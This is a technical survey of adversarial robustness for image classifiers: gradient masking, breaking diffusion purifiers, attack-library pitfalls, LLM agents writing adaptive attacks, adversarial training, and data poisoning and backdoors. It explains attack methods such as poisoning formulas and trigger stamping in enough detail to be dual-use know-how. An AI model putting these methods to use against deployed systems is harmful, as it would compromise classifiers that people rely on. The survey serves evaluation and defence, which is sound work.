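### Masking by accident

Ordinary adversarial training can spoil gradients even without an added component like those in thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that penalises a network when its output for an altered image differs from its output for the original. A setting called β controls the penalty's size. One unstable run scored 28.7% under 10 steps of PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. With the default settings on CIFAR-100, seven of ten runs that differed only in their random seed had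 inflated scores. Small batches, a low β and a high learning rate made the problem more likely. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, revealed the gradient masking.

When a team retrains a classifier regularly, the same code and settings can produce a sound network in one round and a masked one in the next, so testing the training method thoroughly does not replace testing each new model. The short PGD run that many developers use to monitor training does not catch the problem, because masking inflates its score.

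### Diffusion purification

Purification defences clean each image before an ordinary classifier labels it. The most prominent version adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, in the hope that the attacker's perturbation disappears with the noise. DiffPure (2022) is the best-known example.

Computing an exact gradient means backpropagating through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, so early tests used approximations. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that DiffPure's robust accuracy was 81.45% under an attack with approximate gradients and 46.84% with full gradients. For another purifier, GDMP, the figures were 75.59% and 24.06%. AutoAttack, the standard test, also gave these defences too high a score because it was weaker against them than plain PGD combined with EOT. *ADBM* (2024) reported flaws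 in the next round of tests too. One still didn't compute the full gradient, and another used too few steps or too few random draws.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, dispute the idea behind the defence. They prove that a gradient attack on the whole system acts mainly on the diffusion model, making the purifier itself turn the image into one that the classifier mislabels. They attribute the earlier high scores to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purified each adversarial image only once.

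The number of tries matters because the purifier is random. Suppose it neutralises a particular adversarial image 70% of the time. A test that submits the image once will usually count it as robust, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting it through at least once. *DiffBreak* reports that the defence collapses once tests allow for repeated tries. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) separately concluded that single tries overstate robustness, and found that averaging the gradient over all the random draws can weaken an attack. Tramèr and colleagues had already found a simpler case in 2020, a randomised classifier that mislabelled the same unaltered image 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could beat it by sending the image repeatedly.

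*TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion purifiers had 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack from Kassis and colleagues. That attack makes broad, smooth changes and limits how different the image looks rather than the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm of the change, so the 0% isn't directly comparable with the 46.84%. *TARO* also presents a new purifier that was much more robust to the same attack, but its developers ran that test themselves, and purifiers have a poor record once other teams attack them.

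Approximate gradients are still in use. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests a purifier for classifiers that detect fake speech, and uses BPDA with EOT because full gradients require too much computation. Its adaptive results may therefore be too high for the same reason that DiffPure's were. It also leaves one competing defence out of the adaptive test because of the computation required.

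### The same attack in different libraries

An attack can also be weak because of the software that runs it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original researchers' code. The implementations ran with default settings, apart from a few changes to fit a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The targets were five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, some defended and some undefended.

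Nobody knows the smallest change that would fool a given network on a given image, so Cinà and colleagues used the smallest change that any of the attacks found. Together, these smallest changes give the robustness curve of an imaginary best attack. An attack's *optimality* on one network is

(ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the network's clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack breaks every image, A is the area under the tested attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best attack's curve. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%.

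If a network labels both of two images correctly, ρ = 1. If the smallest known changes that fool it are 0.02 and 0.04, ε₀ is 0.04. The best attack's curve is at 100% up to 0.02 and at 50% from there to 0.04, so the area under it is 0.03. An attack that needs changes of 0.03 and 0.04 has an area of 0.035, and its optimality is (0.04 − 0.035)/(0.04 − 0.03), or 50%. An attack's final score for a dataset is its average optimality over all the networks for that dataset.

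No attack reached 100%, which is a reason to combine several. The best attack for the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10 was a version of APGD, at 97.6%. For the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, but the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored 26%.

The cause was a default setting in ART, which starts the attack from five random points at each budget, while the original code starts from one. The benchmark has to run APGD at one budget after another to find the smallest successful change, and ART's version used up its 2,000 passes before it reached the small budgets. The 26% therefore partly reflects the limit on passes, and a team that tests at a single budget with no limit might find that the extra starts help. The gap was smaller with the ℓ∞ norm, 97.5% against 77.5%.

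The original code isn't always the better choice either. On ImageNet with the ℓ∞ norm, the original APGD scored 39.1% with its default cross-entropy loss, while the AdvLib library's version scored 97% with its default DLR loss. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. Testers will notice a crash, but they can easily miss a poor default setting that inflates a classifier's robustness score.

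Teams using an off-the-shelf toolkit can check their setup by first attacking a public model whose robust accuracy is well established. If they measure a robust accuracy of 55% at 8/255 for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, instead of 44%, the setup is at fault. Testers should set the loss, steps and restarts explicitly and report them along with the library version. Running two implementations and counting an input as broken if either one breaks it adds protection for little extra effort. Teams that test malware or network detectors have less guidance, because AttackBench covers only image classifiers.

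### Can language models write adaptive attacks?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason developers skip them or do them badly. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents built on large language models could do the work. An agent receives a defence's code and a description of the defence, usually the paper, and has to write a program that produces adversarial images. A script can check the result by measuring the classifier's accuracy on those images.

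To build the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of research papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and they added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course on evaluating robustness.

The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones. The gap varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the simplified defences and 13% of the real ones, while the later Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%. An agent's success on clean exercises is therefore a poor guide to its success on messy research code. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. But giving an agent the published attack paper didn't improve its success rate much, so memorization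 probably explains little of the result.

These figures describe models from 2025 and earlier. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so 37% is better read as a minimum for current agents. The result also qualifies what Tramèr and colleagues said about automation. Their point that no fixed recipe works on every defence still holds, but an agent can read a defence's code and adjust its attack. Developers could use such agents to attack their own classifiers before release. A successful attack would show that the defence doesn't work as claimed, but a failed one would prove little, since the agents in the study failed to break most of the real defences.

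### Checks that expose a weak test

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows how current researchers check an attack. It tests diffusion purifiers that protect AI agents as they read images of web pages. For two of the purifiers, the researchers extended the attack to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a run of APGD. One purifier's accuracy fell by 2.5 points and the other's by 15, so the original attack on the second had stopped too early. They also raised the budget to 128/255, enough to turn every pixel grey, but accuracy on 10 pages was still 30% and 35%, which means this attack was also too weak unless blind guessing would score as well.

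The table lists the main checks and what each one detects.

| Check | Warning sign | What it detects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run more steps and restarts | Accuracy keeps falling | An attack that stopped too early | The purifier that lost 15 points |
| Compare with a one-step attack | One step does better | Steps that are too small, or a search that is stuck | Rajhans and Khawarey's phishing detector |
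| Remove the budget limit | Some inputs still survive | Faulty attack code or masked gradients | An attack in the Foolbox library that fooled networks on only 38–43% of images |
| Use Square Attack or random sampling | It breaks inputs that the gradient attack missed | Gradients that are zero or misleading | The unstable TRADES runs |
| Transfer adversarial examples from another model | They work better than the white-box attack | Masked gradients in the model under test | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training: 67% under transfer, 80% under the developers' white-box attack |
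| Divide all the category scores by a constant | Accuracy under attack falls, though no label changes | Confidence so high that the gradient rounds to zero | A CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's study |
| Submit the same input repeatedly | The label changes | A score that counts only one try | Diffusion purifiers |

Passing the transfer check is weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

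Some plausible-looking diagnostics don't distinguish a robust network from a less robust one. In Durgule's experiments with pictures of clothing, one network was far more robust than the other, yet during an attack the loss rose in much the same way on both, and the gradients were similarly steady from step to step. The number of steps before the label changed did differ between the two.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test for masked gradients, even though some defences mask gradients without showing any of the signs. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case.

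A tester who suspects masking therefore has to attack the defence itself. Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with plain gradient descent on the complete system, including any preprocessing, and adding complications only if that fails. They recommend this order because it is easier to work out why a simple attack failed. Their successful attacks were all simpler than the adaptive attacks the defences' developers had tried.

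## Adversarial training experiments, from one training run to repeated updates

Adversarial training has held up best of the defences that researchers have re-tested since 2018. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, still call it the most reliable and widely used defence. It is slow and lowers clean accuracy, and a training run can go wrong in ways that clean accuracy doesn't reveal. Regular retraining can also produce a model that fails on inputs where the old one withstood attack, even if the new model's overall score is higher.

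### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training examples small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each example with the largest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

Here θ stands for the weights. The inner maximisation is the evasion attack, and the outer minimisation is training. The loop has four steps:

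1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with PGD from a random start, using the network's current weights. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the altered images, keeping the true labels, and nudge the weights to lower the loss.
4. Take the next batch and attack again, because the weights have changed.

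Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for PGD on a typical neural network, but "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

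A small example shows how adversarial training changes the weights. Suppose a spam filter computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at 1, and labels a message spam if the score is above zero. Spam messages have x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.05, legitimate messages have x₁ = −0.50 and x₂ = −0.05, and the attacker can change each input by up to ε = 0.10. On an unaltered spam message, raising either weight raises the score, so ordinary training increases both. The attacker lowers both inputs by 0.10, to 0.40 and −0.05. Raising w₂ now lowers the score, so adversarial training reduces w₂ but still increases w₁. The second input does help separate spam from legitimate messages, but the attacker can reverse its sign, so training pushes w₂ toward zero.

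The example also shows why the developer has to rerun the attack each time. If the developer altered the messages once and kept training on them, w₂ would fall below zero, because a negative x₂ is a sign of spam in that fixed set. An attacker could then lower the score again by raising x₂ to 0.15. If the developer instead reruns the attack against the current weights, the training messages include that change, which pushes w₂ back up towards zero.

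On CIFAR-10, a network that Mądry and colleagues trained on ordinary images had 95.2% clean accuracy. With adversarial training, clean accuracy was 87.3%, and robust accuracy was 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Results also depended on network size, and some small networks that could learn from ordinary images gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity:

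robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that are close enough to the border between two labels for an attacker to push them across. For the CIFAR-10 network above, the natural error is 12.7% and the boundary error is at least 41.5%.

Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss. For more than two categories, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes these terms as

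L(f(x), y) + β · max KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x))

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the categories, and x′ is the altered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another and is zero when they match. The first term rewards the right label on the unaltered image. The second rewards giving the same answer under attack, whether or not that answer is right.

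With β at zero, this is ordinary training. If β is very large, the easiest solution is to give every image the same probabilities, which no attack can change but which make the classifier useless.

Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 47% for the best earlier defence that had survived re-testing. Much of that improvement turned out to depend on when they stopped training.

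### Robust overfitting

Developers usually train deep networks for as long as their computing budget allows, because extra training rarely makes them worse on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that extra adversarial training can make networks much less robust on new images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout. It reached 56.8% shortly after the 100th pass through the training data, when the schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on adversarial versions of the training images kept falling. They call this decline *robust overfitting*.

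It appeared on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is *early stopping*, which means keeping the network from the point where its robust accuracy peaked. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 56.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as the published TRADES result of 56.6% under the same kind of attack. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, it dropped to 49.4%. The published TRADES figure came from an early checkpoint, while the PGD networks it was compared with were fully trained, so early stopping could account for the gain attributed to the new loss.

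Smoother training schedules, larger networks, penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did better, but the result varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

The best figures in the table are slightly too high because Rice and colleagues used the test images to pick the peak. A developer needs one set of images for choosing when to stop training and another for the final test.

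### Cheaper training and catastrophic overfitting

An attack with N steps needs N gradient computations before each update to the weights, so adversarial training is typically about N times slower than ordinary training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that the original CIFAR-10 code with seven-step PGD took 4,966 minutes (83 hours) on their hardware. Lower-precision arithmetic and a schedule that needs fewer passes through the data cut that to 69 minutes.

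They then looked for attacks that needed less computation. The existing "free" adversarial training method computes the gradients for the image and the weights in the same backward pass, and repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up. They proposed training with FGSM, the one-step attack, starting from a random point within the perturbation budget. The table gives their results for a budget of 8/255, all with the faster training schedule. They measured robust accuracy with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starts.

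| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| "Free", 8 repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| FGSM, no random start, step of 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |

Wong and colleagues conclude that FGSM from a random start is as effective as PGD. That holds against the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD, but PGD with the faster schedule scored 4.6 points higher than FGSM. FGSM training does still make networks robust. On small networks for handwritten digits, exact verification proved 96.8% accuracy at a budget of 0.1 after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

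The two rows with 0% robust accuracy show what Wong and colleagues call *catastrophic overfitting*. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the drop to gradient masking, in which the network learns to make the one-step attack fail without becoming robust.

Wong and colleagues suggest why the starting point and step size matter. Without a random start, FGSM changes every pixel by exactly ε or not at all. With a step of twice ε, the perturbation always ends at the edge of the budget. In both cases, the network never trains on changes between zero and ε, which PGD can use.

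Catastrophic overfitting needs a different check from robust overfitting, which is gradual and shows up only on images that the network didn't train on. Catastrophic overfitting happens suddenly and shows up on the training images too, but only under a multi-step attack. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal it, since the two collapsed networks had higher clean accuracy than any of the others. Wong and colleagues therefore ran PGD on a small batch of training images during training and stopped when accuracy fell sharply. This only partly fixed the failed runs, which reached 39% and 40% robust accuracy.

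Later methods make the collapse less likely. One uses stronger random noise and drops the projection. Another, GradAlign, trains the network to have similar gradients on clean and altered images. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) says such methods still don't adequately explain the mechanism. *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training among its baselines to show whether other methods avoid the collapse.

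### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy but not how accurate an ordinary model would have been. Bunzel filled in the missing figure for the 186 defended models on RobustBench:

| Ranking | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | Mean gap to an ordinary model of matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
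| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |

A researcher who wants to know what adversarial training does to a network should compare the adversarially trained version with the same network trained normally. A buyer can choose any network, so they should compare it with the best ordinary one available. On CIFAR-100 the two gaps differ by 12 points, because the networks that researchers use for adversarial training are often well behind the best ordinary classifiers.

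The matched comparison is inexact because Bunzel couldn't find a published ordinary accuracy for many of the architectures and used that of a related architecture for 94 of the 184 models he matched. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks from 17.5 to 14.0 points, and the range over the four rankings becomes 4.0 to 14.0. About a quarter of the models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking also used extra training data, which would tend to raise their accuracy and hide part of the loss from adversarial training. The cleanest comparison is still the one by Mądry and colleagues, who trained the same architecture with and without adversarial training and found that adversarial training lowered accuracy by 7.9 points. Bunzel's average gap for exact matches in the main CIFAR-10 ranking is also 7.9 points.

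The averages include old and weak models. The ten most robust models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.9 percentage points in accuracy on unperturbed images, about half the average gap for all 98 models. On CIFAR-100, the top ten still trail by 21 points. Theoretical work has not settled how much of this lost accuracy is avoidable.

Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary network labels 95.2% of clean images correctly but no attacked ones, while an adversarially trained network labels 87.3% of clean images and 44% of attacked ones correctly. The second network gives more correct labels only if attackers have altered more than about 15% of the images (7.9 / (7.9 + 44)). This calculation counts every error equally, but for a malware detector, one missed attack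 may do more harm than many false alarms. In that case, adversarial training is worthwhile at a much lower rate of attack.

### Inputs that lose robustness in an update

Suppose a developer has adversarially trained a model and now wants to replace it with a better one. The new model can have a higher average score and still make many errors that the old one didn't. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem for ordinary accuracy. It calls an input a *negative flip* if the old model labels it correctly and the new one doesn't. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights both scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If each network was correct on half of those images, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on about 5% of all images without changing accuracy.

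*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to attacks. A *robustness negative flip* is a test input on which the old model withstands attack but the updated model does not. The flip rate is the number of these flips divided by the number of test inputs. The tester attacks each model separately, so the altered image that fools the new model is usually not one tried on the old model.

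One experiment used seven CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, labeled M1 to M7 in order of robustness, and treated every replacement of one model by another as an update. The models were attacked on 2,000 test images with APGD, an improved version of PGD, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the images withstood the attack on the old model but not on the new one.

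The update from M3 to M5 had the highest rate of the ten that they examined closely. M3 is the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues. Robust error fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, which looks like a small improvement, while the flip rate was 6.30%. In numbers of images, this means:

| | New model withstands attack | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model withstands attack | 1,043 | 126 | 1,169 |
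| Old model fails | 144 | 687 | 831 |
| Total | 1,187 | 813 | 2,000 |

The update fixed 144 images and broke 126, but the score reflects only the net gain of 18. The new model may not be better. If the two models were equally robust and each of the 270 changed images was as likely to improve as to get worse, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √270, or 16 images.

Some of the 126 images may not be real losses, because APGD can miss adversarial examples and the old model may already have been vulnerable on them. A tester can estimate the size of this effect by attacking the old model twice, with different random starts, and counting the images whose result changes.

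The experiment also swapped models that different teams had built with different architectures and training methods. A team that retrains the same network on slightly newer data might see fewer flips, although Yan and colleagues' result suggests that new random starting weights alone would cause some. Angioni and colleagues expect the same problem in malware and spam detectors, which they didn't test.

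### Training the new model to keep old successes

Yan and colleagues reduced ordinary negative flips by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows as the new model's category scores move away from the old model's, and it is weighted more heavily on images that the old model labels correctly. When they retrained the same architecture on ImageNet, the penalty cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% of images with almost no change in accuracy.

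The method preserves accuracy but does nothing to preserve robustness. Angioni and colleagues used it to fine-tune robust models for 12 passes through unaltered training images. On average over ten updates, clean error fell by 4.6 points, but robust error rose by 15.1 points compared with simply installing the new model. In the update from M2 to M5, clean error fell from 12.9% to 5.4%, while robust error rose from 41% to 84%.

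Their own method, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), starts from the new, more robust model and fine-tunes it on adversarial examples x′ with the loss

a · L(f(x′), y) + b · dist(f(x′), f_start(x′)) + c · dist(f(x′), f_old(x′))

The weights a, b and c add up to 1, and "dist" is half the squared distance between two models' category scores. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second keeps the model close to the one it started from, so that it doesn't lose the improvements. The third pulls the model towards the old one, but applies only where the old model labels x′ correctly. The attack inside the training loop tries to raise the sum of all three terms.

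They prove that a learning method under this kind of constraint can still approach the best model that satisfies it as training data grows, and at the usual rate of convergence. The proof doesn't establish how many flips will remain with a real network and 40,000 images.

In practice, nearly all of the robustness negative flips remained. Averaged over the ten updates, RCAT lowered their rate from 4.93% to 4.75%, a reduction of 0.18 percentage points, or about four images in 2,000. It reduced flips in seven updates and increased them in three. It also lowered clean error by 1.6 points and raised robust error by 0.3, so it is a much safer way to gain accuracy than fine-tuning on clean images. But it only mitigates the problem it was designed to solve, as Angioni and colleagues acknowledge.

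### New types of attack arriving in sequence

In these experiments, the attack stayed the same while the model changed. Attackers also invent new methods, and a developer may have to update a deployed model to withstand them. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*.

A defence achieves *continual adaptive robustness* if its average loss stays within two limits. At time t, the loss on each input is measured under whichever attack known by then raises it most. The average must normally stay below a strict limit, δ_known, but for a grace period Δt after a new attack appears, it may rise as far as a looser limit, δ_unknown. The model therefore needs some resistance to attacks that nobody has described yet, and the developer has to restore full robustness before the grace period ends, without losing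 robustness to older attacks.

The obvious approach is to fine-tune the model on each new attack as it appears. Dai and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. They first trained a network against ℓ2 changes, then fine-tuned it against three more attacks in turn: a slight image warp, an ℓ∞ attack with the usual budget of 8/255, and a colour shift. Each round used only the newest attack.

| Latest attack used in training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 | Warping | ℓ∞ | Colour shift | Union of all four |
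|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Warping | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 88.0% | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Colour shift | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

Training against warping raised accuracy under that attack from 2% to 55%, but the next two updates erased almost all of that gain. After three updates, union accuracy was barely higher than at the start. If the developer had tested the final model only on clean images and the newest attack, they would have measured accuracies of 90% and 69% and seen no sign of a problem.

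Dai and colleagues prove a bound that suggests a remedy. Let r₁(x) be the furthest that attack 1 can move the network's category scores for input x, measured as a straight-line distance, and let r₂(x) be the same for attack 2. With high probability, the average losses L₁ and L₂ under the two attacks satisfy

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M × average of (r₁(x) + r₂(x)) + D

M is the most the loss can change when the scores move by one unit, and D is an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Both attacks start from the same unaltered scores, so the scores they produce can be at most r₁ + r₂ apart. If M is 1.4 and the average distances are 0.5 and 0.3, the losses differ by at most 1.4 × 0.8 ≈ 1.1, plus D. The bound covers only the gap between the two losses, which is zero even for a useless network that gives every input the same scores.

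They therefore keep the usual loss and add a penalty proportional to how far the training attack can move the scores. This is close to TRADES, but with straight-line distance in place of the KL divergence. The penalty helped most against attacks that the network had never trained on. After the first round of training, which used only ℓ2 attacks, accuracy under warping was 48% with the penalty and 2% without it, and union accuracy was 31% compared with 1%. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points. The warping and colour-shift figures are less reliable than the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures because they come from 20-step attacks rather than AutoAttack.

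Fine-tuning still needs to include old attacks when the penalty is used. When it used only the newest attack, union accuracy after the last update was 19% even with the penalty. The better methods also *replay* old attacks. One picks a known attack for each batch, with a higher probability for attacks that cause more errors. Its final union accuracy was 29.44% without the penalty and 34.92% with it, which is the 5.48-point gain that Dai and colleagues report.

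Replay did slightly better without any penalty, reaching 36.02%, when it ran every known attack on every image and trained on the worst result. By the reported times, the whole sequence took about 27 hours with either method, because the penalty nearly doubled the length of the first training run. But the penalty made updates faster. The last one took 3.4 hours with the penalty and 8.5 without it, which matters if the grace period is short.

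Training a new network from scratch on all four attacks gave the highest union accuracy, 37.44%, but took 61 hours. Training from scratch also beat fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-category subset of ImageNet, but Dai and colleagues leave open which approach is better in general. Neither approach comes close to protecting against every attack. In a separate test with 12 types of attack, no network trained against a single type had a union accuracy above 8.4%, with or without a penalty.

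### What to keep from one retraining cycle to the next

To count robustness negative flips, a team needs the old model's result for every test input under every attack, not just its overall score. For 2,000 images and ten attacks, that is 20,000 yes-or-no entries. The team can then set a limit on flips as well as a minimum score. The update from M3 to M5 would meet a rule that robust accuracy must not fall, but not a rule that at most 3% of inputs may lose their robustness. The comparison requires the same inputs in both tests, so when the team adds newer data, it should report results for the old and new inputs separately.

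The team also needs the code and settings of every attack it has used, including those the current model handles easily. Dai and colleagues trained a model against warping, but it lost nearly all of its robustness to warping within two updates, and only a test with the old attack could reveal the loss.

After each update, a team has to run every attack again, from the beginning, against the new weights. The successful images saved from attacks on the old model all come from inputs on which it had already failed, while robustness negative flips occur on the other inputs, where the attack found nothing to save. Saved images are also weaker than fresh attacks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network labelled 64.2% of images correctly when they were crafted against an independently trained copy of it, but 50.0% when the same seven-step attack was run directly on the network. An earlier version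 of a classifier resembles such a copy, so a team that replays old images could overestimate the new model's robustness by a similar amount.

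## Poisoning experiments and what perturbation tests fail to detect

Retraining also brings in new data, and an attacker may have supplied some of it. A perturbation test can reveal poisoning only if the poison causes errors within the test's perturbation budget, and backdoors and targeted poisons can work without causing such errors.

### Label flipping

In label flipping, the attacker changes the training labels but not the inputs. Random flips do little harm to a classifier that averages over many examples. Suppose 20% of the images in a set of handwritten digits have random wrong labels. Of the images that show a 3, 80% still have the right label, while each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 2%. A classifier that assigns the most common label among similar images will still label them 3.

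This explains why flipped labels barely harmed the random forest that Khan and Abusaqer tested, whose trees vote, but did harm the linear model. The same was true on pictures of clothing, where the forest lost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. More flips did not always do more harm. A linear support vector machine lost 6.6 points on the clothing pictures with 10% of labels flipped and 6.0 points with 20%. Each figure comes from a single training run and 2,000 test images, so differences this small may be due to chance.

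### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

An attacker can do more damage by working out how each poisoned example will change the trained classifier. Suppose a spam filter counts the suspicious words in a message and sets its threshold halfway between the average count for legitimate messages and the average for spam. If it trains on four legitimate messages averaging 2 suspicious words and four spam messages averaging 8, the threshold is 5.

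The attacker wants a spam message with 6 suspicious words to get through, and can add one training message labelled legitimate. If that message has v suspicious words, the legitimate average becomes (8 + v)/5 and the threshold becomes (48 + v)/10. With v = 13, the threshold is 6.1 and the spam passes.

This problem has two levels because the attacker chooses v, and training then turns v into a threshold. The general form is:

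choose P to maximise the average of L(f_P(x), y) on clean data, where f_P is the classifier that minimises the training loss on data containing P

For a neural network, finding f_P takes a full training run for every candidate poison P, so attackers approximate. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) compared several approximations on CIFAR-10. One trained a second network to generate the poison and took 7,412 minutes, or about five days. Methods that used an ordinary trained classifier took 30 to 39 minutes. The quickest method took about six seconds and added a fixed random pattern to every image, using a different pattern for each class.

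All of these attacks altered every training image by at most 8/255 and left the labels correct. Ordinary training on unpoisoned images reached 94.6% accuracy on clean test images. Accuracy fell to 15.8% with the five-day attack and to 10.1%, no better than guessing, with the fixed patterns. The network learns to rely on the patterns because they are an easier clue to the label than the picture is, and it then fails on clean test images because they don't contain the patterns. A routine accuracy test would expose this kind of poisoning unless the attacker had also altered the test images.

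### Clean-label poisoning

To get one chosen image mislabelled without control of the labels, an attacker has to rely on altering the training images. An early clean-label method, *feature collision*, chooses each poisoned image p to minimise

‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖² + β · ‖p − b‖²

Here t is the target image, b is an ordinary image of another class, and φ(·) is the list of numbers that a network's last layer uses to choose a label. Suppose the attacker wants a certain photograph of an aeroplane labelled as a frog. They alter pictures of frogs so that the last layer receives nearly the same numbers as it does for the aeroplane. A human labeller still labels the altered pictures as frogs. When the network learns to do the same, it also labels the aeroplane as a frog.

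Feature collision requires the attacker to know φ, which changes if the owner trains a network from scratch. *Gradient matching*, also called Witches' Brew, avoids this problem by making small changes to the poisoned images so that training on them moves the weights in the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, 1% of the training set, each altered by at most 8/255. The classifier gave the target the attacker's label in 75% of 20 trials, while clean accuracy stayed at about 95%.

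### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, a training image x stamped with the trigger becomes

x̃ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

where t is now the trigger pattern and m is 1 for pixels inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Training rewards the network for linking the patch to the attacker's chosen label, and because the patch is always the same, this is easy to learn. The rest of the training data teaches the network to classify unstamped images normally.

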